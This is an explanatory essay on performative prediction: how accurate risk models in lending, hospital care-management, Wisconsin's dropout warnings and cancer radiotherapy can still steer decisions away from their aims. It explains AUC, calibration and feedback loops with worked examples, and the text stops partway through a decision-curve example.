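# How accurate model outputs can lead a decision system away from its aim

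## What it means for every output to be right and the outcome wrong

Banks, hospitals, police forces and schools use predictive models to decide how to treat people. A model estimates how likely a borrower is to default or a patient to die, and staff or another program act on the estimate. Engineers usually judge such a system by comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards. Each prediction can be correct while the decisions based on them lead steadily away from what the system's owners wanted. This often happens because the decisions change the events the model predicts. Sociologists have studied a simple form of this problem, the self-fulfilling prophecy, since the 1940s. Computer scientists now study the broader problem as *performative prediction*, the mathematics of predictions that influence what they predict.

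### A bank that raises its own default rate

Lending is a common illustration. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the research on performative prediction, opens with a bank that charges risky applicants more and so pushes some of them into default. The numbers that follow are invented.

A bank makes 10,000 one-year loans a year, all at 8% interest, and wants a smaller share of them to end in default. It trains a model on its past loans to estimate each applicant's risk of default. The model gives 1,000 applicants a risk of 10% and the other 9,000 a risk of 2%. Both figures are right, because similar borrowers in the bank's files defaulted at those rates. To cover its expected losses, the bank now charges 14% interest to anyone with a risk of 8% or more. Some of these borrowers can't manage the higher payments, and 160 of the 1,000 default within the year,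 compared with the 100 who would have defaulted at 8% interest. The bank retrains the model on the new loans. The group's estimated risk is now 16%, which is also right. If nothing else changes, another 160 people default the next year, as predicted.

Each estimate, 10% or 16%, is an *output* of the model. The *target* is the measurable quantity that engineers train and test the model to predict, here default within the year. The *aim* is the outcome the bank wants, which is fewer defaults than it would have had without the model. A *decision rule* turns outputs into actions, here through a threshold at 8%. The *records* are the files of past loans and how they ended. An output is *locally correct* if it passes the test people apply to it using the records they have at the time. The *trajectory* is the sequence of outputs, interest rates, defaults and records from year to year. A system is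 in *drift from the aim* when its trajectory moves away from the aim while its outputs stay locally correct.

*Calibration*, one standard measure of accuracy, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It slips for a year, when the model predicts that 10% of the high-risk group will default and 16% do, and retraining restores it. *Discrimination*, another standard measure, is how well the scores rank people who default above people who repay. Statisticians measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the old interest rate, 100 of the bank's 280 defaulters came from the high-risk group, and the AUC was 0.63. At the new rate, 160 of 340 do, and the AUC is 0.69. The AUC rose because the new rate made high-risk borrowers more likely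 to default, which made defaulters easier to tell apart from repayers. A manager with only these two measures would think the model had improved, even though defaults rose by a fifth.

The model's first output, a 10% risk of default, was correct for loans at 8% interest, which was the rate the old records covered. One could object that it was never right, because such borrowers then defaulted 16% of the time, but they did so at 14% interest. The later estimate of 16% is correct for that interest rate. To choose a rate well, the bank needed both estimates at once, and it never had a model that gave both.

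Whether anything has gone wrong also depends on the aim. Suppose each loan is $10,000 and defaulters pay no interest. The extra interest then outweighs the losses from extra defaults as long as the bank loses less than about $7,600 on each extra default. A bank that cared only about profit might consider the same outcome, with its 160 defaults, a success. People who disagree about what a system is for will therefore disagree about whether it has drifted.

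The bank's records could also reach 16% without anyone becoming more likely to default. Suppose 375 of the 900 high-risk applicants who would have repaid find a cheaper loan elsewhere. The 100 who would have defaulted anyway now make up 16% of the 625 who remain. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) builds a synthetic lending market on this mechanism. Each borrower has a risk score *x* between 0 and 1 and defaults with probability σ(2*x* − 1), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. This relation stays fixed while the pool of borrowers changes. As the lender's model becomes more severe, a growing share of borrowers, up to 80%, comes from a group whose scores average 0.71, while the rest average 0.5. By these formulas, the default rate can climb from 50% towards 58% while each individual's risk stays the same.

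*Do Interest Rates Matter* (Dehejia, Morduch and Montgomery, 2016) describes an experiment that gives some support to the general pattern. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with a South African consumer lender that randomised the interest rates it offered to former clients by letter. Rates above the lender's usual ones led to substantially less borrowing and substantially worse repayment. Because the lender set the rates at random, the worse repayment cannot be explained simply by riskier clients being charged more. Higher rates may have made payments harder to meet, put off safer clients, or both. The six-point jump in the invented example keeps the arithmetic simple, and a real bank might see a much smaller one.

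### The general argument

The same reasoning applies well beyond lending. It needs four premises:

1. People judge a model's outputs against the records they have.
2. The outputs change what people do.
3. What people do changes later outcomes, the records, or the people who rely on the outputs.
4. The records do not measure the aim.

If all four premises hold, a system can move further from its aim while its measured accuracy stays high. Later sections test these premises against real systems, where each sometimes fails.

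The fourth premise holds for the bank even though its files list every default. The bank wanted the model to prevent defaults, and checking whether it did requires comparing a borrower's actual loan with the one the same person would have had at 8%. The files contain only the actual loan. Defaults could have risen from 280 to 340 in a bad year even if the model prevented some.

The philosopher of science Kopec (2011) shows in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that announcing a prediction can change how strongly its success supports the hypothesis behind it. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the support. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between two candidates, X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that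 A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false, a ratio of 3. If the analyst announces the prediction and B votes for X as a result, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2. The ratio drops to 2, so X's victory is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. With other reactions from the voters, Kopec gets a ratio of 4, or one below 1, where a correct prediction counts against the hypothesis. If the announcement alone settles the result, the ratio is 1 and the prediction's success provides no evidence about the hypothesis.

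The bank cannot tell from its records whether the higher interest rate causes more of its high-risk applicants to default, which is the question that matters most to it. These applicants may default 16% of the time whatever they pay, or 10% of the time at the old rate and 16% at the new one. As long as the bank charges everyone in the group 14%, its records will show 16% defaulting in either case, so collecting more of them will not help.

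The third premise covers several mechanisms. A system contains a *feedback loop* when actions based on its outputs change the world or the records, and those changes shape later outputs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. In lending, a decision can alter who applies in the future (a sampling loop), an applicant's actual ability to repay (an individual loop), the credit score the lender uses to judge that ability (a feature loop), or whether the loan ends in default (an outcome loop). It can also alter which cases enter the training data (an ML model loop), since a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Several loops can run at once. People may also respond strategically, for example by opening extra credit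 lines to improve their score, and Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial. Feedback loops are not always harmful. In one of the paper's simulations, a recommender system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, and feedback from users' clicks removed the error.

The argument shows only that accurate outputs can lead a system away from its aim. Whether they do depends on how people use them. Suppose the bank had instead offered its high-risk group a lower rate, and only 7% had defaulted. The model's prediction of 10% would then look too high, but the bank would be closer to its aim. A randomised experiment suggests such a policy could work. In *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, Aydın (2024) found that, of the kinds of debt relief on offer, cutting the interest rate reduced missed payments most, even though it lowered the payments least. Fybish and Susnjak describe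 a similar case in a hospital, where staff follow up patients with a high predicted risk of readmission and the patients stay well. Such predictions are *self-negating*, meaning that they make the predicted outcome less likely because people act on them. A reviewer who ranked systems by accuracy alone would mark down both the bank and the hospital, even though acting on the predictions led to better outcomes.

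### Origins of the idea

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in 1928. He argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Forecasters of natural events did not have this problem. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible.

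*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a prediction that comes true because people believe it. In Merton's parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start. The danger is that the outcome then appears to vindicate the belief, which Merton called a "reign of error". In a footnote, Merton named the reverse the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen.

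The bank with the risk model does not quite fit Merton's definition, because its first estimate was true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) offers a definition that fits better, since it does not require the belief to be false. It requires that a different belief would have led to a different reality, and that at least some of the people involved misread the order of causes, taking the belief as a mere reflection of how things already stood. A bank would misread the causes in this way if it concluded from its retrained model that its applicants were 16% risks all along, even if every number was accurate.

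In 1954 two papers answered Morgenstern's pessimism, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. The three authors asked whether a forecaster could publish a prediction, let people react to it, and still be right. If the prediction is ŷ and the outcome that follows its publication is R(ŷ), both between 0 and 1, the prediction comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. Such a prediction exists whenever R is continuous, because the graph of R then runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right and must touch the diagonal where prediction and outcome are equal.

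Later economists found limits to this result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a market economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster must know the whole function R, including how much people will believe the forecast, to find the correct number.

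Decision rules with thresholds can also put breaks in the curve. Suppose borrowers get help if their estimated risk is 8% or more, and that help cuts their default rate from 10% to 5%. No estimate is then correct, because an estimate of 10% leads to a default rate of 5%, while an estimate of 5% leaves the rate at 10%. Or suppose the bank charges its higher rate only when the estimated risk is 12% or more. Estimates of 10% and 16% are now both correct, since the group defaults at 10% on the old rate and 16% on the higher one. A test of accuracy gives no reason to prefer either estimate, though the higher one leads to 60 more defaults. Machine-learning researchers call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own use produces leaves it unchanged, and both estimates meet that condition.

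A 2026 commentary published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes "behavioral drift" in software agents, programs that repeatedly retrieve information, reason over it and act. An agent may retrieve relevant but incomplete information, draw a plausible conclusion, act on it without error, and then use the result as context for the next round. According to the commentary, each step is valid but the trajectory is not. The commentary includes no measurements, but it extends the older idea to systems in which a model's outputs change its own later inputs, even if no member of the public reacts.

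### How it differs from other failures

A model can be wrong. If the bank's high-risk group had defaulted 16% of the time at the old interest rate, an estimate of 10% would have been a mistake, and the bank could have caught it by checking its own files. Other mistakes are harder to catch. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* describes "epistemic drift", in which a model passes its standard checks while its outputs gradually become less accurate. That problem calls for a better check against the facts. The bank's 16% would pass any such check, because 16% of the group do default.

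Small errors can also accumulate. A navigator whose compass is one degree out will be about a mile off course after sixty miles, though no single reading looks alarming. The O'Reilly commentary includes both cases like this, in which slightly poor decisions build on one another, and cases in which every step is valid. It helps to keep the two kinds apart, because a more precise compass would solve the navigator's problem, but the bank would not benefit from a more precise risk model.

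The effects of using a model are hardest to distinguish from changes that the model did not cause. A recession, for example, could also raise defaults in the high-risk group from 10% to 16%. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous, and those caused by using the model endogenous. The two can produce identical records but require opposite responses. After a recession, the bank should retrain the model because the old estimate describes conditions that no longer exist. If the bank's own interest rate caused the defaults, retraining would wrongly count the effect of that rate as part of the borrowers' own risk. To find out which has happened, the bank would have to lend to some high-risk applicants at the old rate and see how many repay.

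## Accurate predictions of something other than the aim

A model's target can differ from its owners' aim before anyone acts on its predictions. The bank had records of default, the event it worried about, but many organisations have no direct record of what matters to them, such as how much care a patient needs. They instead train a model on something they do record. The model can predict that quantity well, and help can still go to the wrong people. Even when the target is close to the aim, a good estimate of someone's risk may not show what would reduce it.

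### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. The study used data from a large teaching hospital on nearly 50,000 patients with commercial insurance or Medicare, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

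The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the program treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. The researchers compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, according to a summary by the health-policy foundation NIHCM. The Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes and kidney failure.

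The cause was unequal access to care, which led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on white patients. Healthcare Dive puts the difference at $1,801 a year. If one of two patients with the same illnesses will receive $1,801 less care next year, a perfect cost forecast ranks that patient lower. A more accurate model would therefore not have closed the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

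A conventional test of validity would probably have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that such a test would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model. Cost was not a careless choice, either. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, so cost is what their files contain.

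The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. The researchers then worked with the company to test a version that predicted a combination of future costs and flare-ups of chronic conditions, which cut the disparity by more than 80%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the original study covered only one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's larger analysis partly addresses that concern, but only for the same product.

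### Why this is not Goodhart's law

The hospital case resembles Goodhart's law, a rule from economics. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means a goal, not the quantity a model predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a family buys more books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in a home. Once families buy books to raise a score, the number of books becomes a weaker sign of how much a family values knowledge.

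Goodhart's law therefore describes a measure that was informative until people started aiming at it. Nobody needed to manipulate health costs for the hospital's program to go wrong, because costs already understated Black patients' needs in the records used to build the software. Keeping a formula secret can protect a measure from gaming, but it would not have helped these patients, who needed a model with a different target.

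### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In Wisconsin, the prediction target looked almost identical to the aim. The state wanted more students to finish high school on time, and its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicts whether each student will. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* traces the system to a budget dispute. In 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor cut the money, and the department began piloting DEWS the next year.

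DEWS uses more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the student's chance of graduating on time. It then adds and subtracts a margin of error, about three percentage points for most students, to get a range. It labels a student high-risk if the whole range is below 78.5%, low-risk if the whole range is above 78.5%, and moderate-risk otherwise. Counsellors mainly use the labels to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first.

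*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students with the students' actual outcomes.

| DEWS label | Approximate share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |

The scores had an AUC of 0.80, so they ranked students fairly well. The Markup nevertheless reported that DEWS is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicts that a student won't graduate on time, because most students with a high-risk label do graduate. The label means that a student's chance of graduating is below 78.5%, so it can be accurate for a group in which 70% graduate. It is wrong for most of that group only if someone reads it as a forecast that the student will drop out.

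Schools could easily read it that way. They receive a list with a red mark beside the name of each student labelled high-risk, and educators told The Markup that they had little training in how the predictions were made. Students called the labels stigmatising and discouraging.

The scores were also too pessimistic, and more so for some students than others, which an overall AUC can fail to show. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students who graduated 80% of the time, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. A school working up from the lowest score would reach the white students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate. This worked against the state's hope of narrowing its racial gaps. A well-calibrated score would have given neither group a high-risk label, since 80% is above the cut-off.

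The Markup says that DEWS is wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students, but Perdomo and colleagues found that its probabilities were closer to the truth for non-white students. Both can be right, because errors can be counted in several ways. Suppose that 70% of students with the label and 97% of those without it graduate in every group, so the label means the same thing in each. If 40% of one group and 5% of another get the label, about 32% of the graduates in the first group will have had it, compared with about 4% in the second.

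Counting wrong labels also can't show whether the system works, because a student labeled high-risk is supposed to get help that keeps them in school. If the help works, the label turns out to be wrong.

### Did the labels help anyone graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label leads to useful help by using a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A student whose upper figure is 78.4% gets a high-risk label, while one at 78.6% gets a moderate one. The two students are otherwise nearly alike, so if the high-risk label brings useful help, those just below the cut-off should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it. The researchers took the 1,888 students within one percentage point of the cut-off, fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

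They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -2 to 12. A gain of 5 points would be substantial, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm. The Markup reported the result as "no effect", which the evidence does not establish. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, and students with much poorer prospects might benefit more or less. Randomised trials of similar systems in other schools found little beyond a small fall in chronic absence.

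The researchers then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students. Of the 11% whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% chosen by the school-level model.

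The full model was better at finding likely dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this would not have produced more graduates. Suppose the available help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so helping 11% of them would produce roughly 360 more graduates whichever list the schools used.

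The argument depends on tutoring working equally well for both groups. If it helped the students who were struggling most more than others, the individual scores would be worth having. It could also work best for students just short of the standard, which would favour the school-level list, because students on it had better attendance and test scores. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied between groups of students, but their estimate was so uncertain that they could easily have missed a difference.

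School-level targeting also overlooks struggling students in successful districts. It works in Wisconsin largely because school districts there are so segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. The researchers warn against applying their result to a place as different as New York City. They conclude that in Wisconsin, finding help that works is harder than identifying the students who need it.

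### Knowing a risk and knowing what reduces it

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) explains why an accurate forecast can be a poor guide to action. A student may be heading for failure because of weak calculus skills or long hours in a paid job. Tutoring would help with the first problem and financial aid with the second. Midterm grades may predict failure well in both cases without showing which kind of help to offer.

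In their simplest mathematical model, a student can need money, tutoring or both, and succeeds only if free of both problems. Suppose each problem affects a quarter of students, independently of the other. Out of every 16 students, nine then have neither problem, three need only money, three need only tutoring, and one needs both. The college can offer each student one kind of help.

A perfect forecast identifies the seven students who will fail, but not why. If the college tutors all seven, it rescues three. If it has no forecast and checks only whether each student is short of money, it finds four who are, and giving them aid also rescues three. Being short of money predicts failure less accurately, since it misses the three students who need only tutoring, but the college rescues as many students with four interventions instead of seven. If tutoring is cheap, the college can also offer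 it to the other 12 students and rescue three more.

Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version for outcomes that either happen or don't. If a college can learn only one fact about each student, a perfect forecast of the outcome is the most useful one only when a single action would work for everyone. The proof assumes that the college already knows how each problem leads to failure and could measure anything, but a real college may have no practical way to collect a more useful fact.

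A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because people already know what umbrellas do and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Liu, Raji and colleagues contrast this with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, who needs to know how the patient would fare with and without it. They write Y(0) for a person's outcome without help and Y(1) for the outcome with it. A risk score ranks people by expected Y(0), but to get the most benefit from a limited number of places, an agency should rank them by the expected difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

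The two rankings can be very different. One US program predicts who is likely to stay on unemployment benefits for a long time and requires those people to use employment and training services. As Liu, Raji and colleagues recount, Black and colleagues (2003) improved on the predictions of earlier models in other states, but found that how long someone was likely to stay on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

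*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports that giving help to the people at highest risk still tends to do more good than giving it out at random. Choosing people by expected benefit did even better in simulations with an accurate estimate of that benefit. But real datasets can be too small to provide that estimate, because learning who benefits is harder than learning who is at risk. An agency may also prefer to help the worst-off even if others would gain more, and a risk score suits that aim.

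Predictions can also be part of a program that works. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

Even a model that predicts benefit does not capture the whole aim. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, imagine a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they receive aid. Maximising accuracy treats every correct prediction as equally valuable, regardless of who the student is or how much passing would change their life. Rosenfeld and Xu regard this as a choice about who should benefit, even if the school did not intend to make one.

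### When more accuracy is worth the cost

A better model could still find more of the people who need help. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares that gain with the gain from screening more people. It considers an agency that ranks everyone with a model, screens as many people as its capacity allows, and judges itself by the share of the worst-off it reaches. The agency can increase that share by expanding its screening capacity or by raising the model's R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

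The prediction-access ratio is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equal increase in R². At a ratio of 2, an extra percentage point of capacity reaches twice as many of the worst-off as an extra point of R². Screening more people is then better value unless it costs more than twice as much as improving the predictions.

For outcomes and errors that follow a normal distribution, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than there are in that group. Better prediction helps most at the extremes. When a model explains almost nothing, a little information is a great improvement on guesswork. When it explains almost everything and the agency can screen just enough people to reach everyone in need, more accuracy removes the last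 mistakes.

A test of the idea used records of more than 550,000 spells of unemployment in Germany, about 15% of which lasted over a year. The model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells caught 28% of the long-term cases, and screening 25% caught 56%. An agency would have to screen about 40% to catch three quarters. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the full model.

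These calculations measure how many people an agency finds but not whether it helps them, and they leave out any harm from false alarms. An agency with nothing useful to offer would gain little from a better model or more screening.

Improving accuracy can also take time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who learns more about each person every year while some people drop out. Those at highest risk are the easiest to recognise early, and they tend to leave first. The people who remain are more alike and harder to rank, so the ranking can get worse even as the planner's estimate for each person improves.

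Waiting also reduces what help can achieve. If a student has a probability *p* of dropping out each year and help removes that risk completely, helping with *n* years left lowers the student's chance of dropping out by 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a student with a 50% yearly risk, the reduction is 94 percentage points with four years left and 50 with one. Without help, seven out of eight such students will have dropped out before that last year.

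Shirali and colleagues show that the case for acting early is stronger when risks are very unequal or the budget is large. They found the same pattern in simulations, including one based on a US survey in which about 7% of students dropped out. Their model assumes that each person's risk stays the same from year to year, and they do not recommend early or late action for any particular policy. Acting early would be feasible in Wisconsin. DEWS produces its first scores in fifth grade, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that school and district data can forecast graduation reliably from the time a child enrols.

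## Forecasts that guide treatment and come true because of it

Unlike Wisconsin's schools, which gave more help to students with poor forecasts, doctors sometimes give less treatment to patients with poor forecasts, because the treatment is scarce or they expect it to fail. If the treatment would have worked, patients who go without it do worse, which makes the forecast look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUC stays the same or rises.

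Doctors already use some forecasts like this. Researchers designed prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably wouldn't help them. The goal is reasonable, but a patient's poor outlook doesn't show that treatment won't help.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

In the paper's main hypothetical example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers train a model on the centre's records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner,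 so the centre stops treating them.

However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, which in the example don't respond at all. The centre therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who benefit and continues giving it to patients with slow-growing tumours.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

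| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-tumour survivors | Fast-tumour survivors | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 0.70 |

The model gives only two scores, a higher one for slow tumours and a lower one for fast tumours. With two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of non-survivors with the lower score, as the proof in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint shows.

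- Under the old policy, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumours (58.3%), and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast ones (62.5%). The average is 60.4%, an AUC of about 0.60.
- Under the new policy, 70 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours, and 70 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones. Both shares are 70%, so the AUC is 0.70.

Twenty more patients die within six months. The AUC still rises, as it did at the bank, because the gap between the two groups has widened.

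Treating only the patients with fast tumours would have spared 100 people the side effects, as many as the centre's policy does, and kept survival at 70% and 50% and the AUC at 0.60. This alternative is better for patients despite its lower AUC, but a forecast of survival alone would not have led the centre to it.

### When a higher AUC means harm

In the formal version, each patient has one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. It now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same.

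Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than under the old policy. Since only one group's treatment changes, harm to that group also lowers the average for all patients. They call a model *self-fulfilling*, for a given threshold, if its AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one.

This sense of "self-fulfilling" is looser than Merton's. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive, and only 30% did, but its ranking of patients held, more strongly than before. A model that helps patients can also be self-fulfilling by this definition.

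The main result is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. If a model predicts survival and the treatment never lowers the chance of survival in either group, then giving the treatment only to patients with good forecasts cannot reduce the model's AUC. If the hospital used to treat everyone, and the treatment was helping the patients who lose it, the new policy is also harmful. Neither condition depends on how well the model predicted the old outcomes, so a high AUC on past records, including records from other hospitals, does not guarantee that acting on the model will help.

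The unusual biology of the radiotherapy example isn't necessary either. Suppose the treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in both groups, from 50% to 70% for slow tumours and from 30% to 50% for fast ones. Now compare two hospitals that adopt the same model and treat only patients with slow tumours:

- The first hospital used to treat everyone. Its overall survival falls from 60% to 50%.
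- The second used to treat no one. Its overall survival rises from 40% to 50%.

Both hospitals see the AUC rise from 0.60 to 0.70, and from then on their records look identical. The records alone don't show that the model caused 20 deaths at one hospital and prevented 20 at the other. Finding this out requires knowing whom each hospital treated before using the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possibilities in a table, which can be condensed as follows:

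| What the model predicts | Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
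| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A rise in the AUC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, and because only one group's treatment has changed, the wider gap must come from that group. In the table's first row, patients with a poor outlook lose their treatment, so a wider gap means that they are doing even worse. In the second row, patients with a good outlook gain treatment, so a wider gap means that they are doing even better.

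The last row includes a common use of risk models, giving a preventive drug to people at high risk. Suppose a clinic has not yet given anyone the drug, and a model divides its 200 patients into a high-risk half, in which 30 would have heart attacks, and a low-risk half, in which 10 would. The AUC is 0.66. The clinic starts treating the high-risk half, and heart attacks in that half fall to 15. The AUC drops to 0.56 because the two halves now have more similar risks. A better drug might cut the number to 10, the same as in the low-risk half. The AUC would then be 0.5, no better than chance, even though the clinic would have prevented 20 heart attacks.

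Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might abandon a useful model because its accuracy had fallen. They suggest it could be relevant to evaluations such as Wong and colleagues' 2021 study of a widely used sepsis model. A low AUC can also mean that a model works poorly in a new hospital, and the AUC alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

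### What calibration can detect

Calibration is harder to preserve than a ranking because it depends on the probabilities themselves. The radiotherapy model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but under the new policy 30% do. A calibration check would detect this difference.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Suppose a model's probabilities match the outcomes under the old policy. They will also match the outcomes under the new policy only if, in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it makes no difference to the outcome. The reason is a simple equation for each group:

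new survival rate − old survival rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

The change in treatment is 1 for a group that gains it, −1 for a group that loses it and 0 otherwise. The model predicts the old survival rate, so it remains correct only if the right-hand side is zero. For patients with fast tumours, the right-hand side is −1 × 20 percentage points, which equals the model's error.

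A model that stays calibrated without refitting has therefore not changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes, so its use in treatment decisions has neither harmed nor helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't useful for deciding treatment.

A fixed model that harms patients by this route must therefore lose its calibration. If nothing else has changed, the policy has hurt a group when fewer of its patients survive than predicted, and helped it when more do.

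A hospital could easily miss this warning if it refitted the model to the new outcomes, as the bank did with its default estimates. The refitted model correctly predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. If the centre's threshold is 60%, the centre still treats only patients with slow tumours, and 20 more patients in every 200 die than under the original policy. The refitted model also satisfies the theorem, because it was fitted to records made under the harmful policy.

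Refitting can even make the policy look better justified. The estimate for patients with fast tumours used to be 10 points below the threshold and is now 30 points below it. A doctor looking at the new estimate would see a very poor outlook and no sign that half of these patients used to survive with radiotherapy.

The proof assumes that all patients with the same score are of one kind. If they differ, gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose two equally large groups both have a predicted survival of 50%, and both stop receiving a treatment. Survival falls to 30% in the group the treatment was helping and rises to 70% in the group it was hurting. The average is still 50%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though one group was seriously harmed.

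### Does good calibration make a model safe?

Research on decision-curve analysis is more favourable to calibration. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows that acting on a calibrated model is, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. The method assumes that the treatment threshold is set where the benefits and harms of treatment balance.

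The guarantee applies only to the average, as the paper demonstrates with 50 men and 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model gives two scores:

- A score of 80% covers 10 men whose real risk is 40% and 40 women whose real risk is 90%. Their average risk is 80%.
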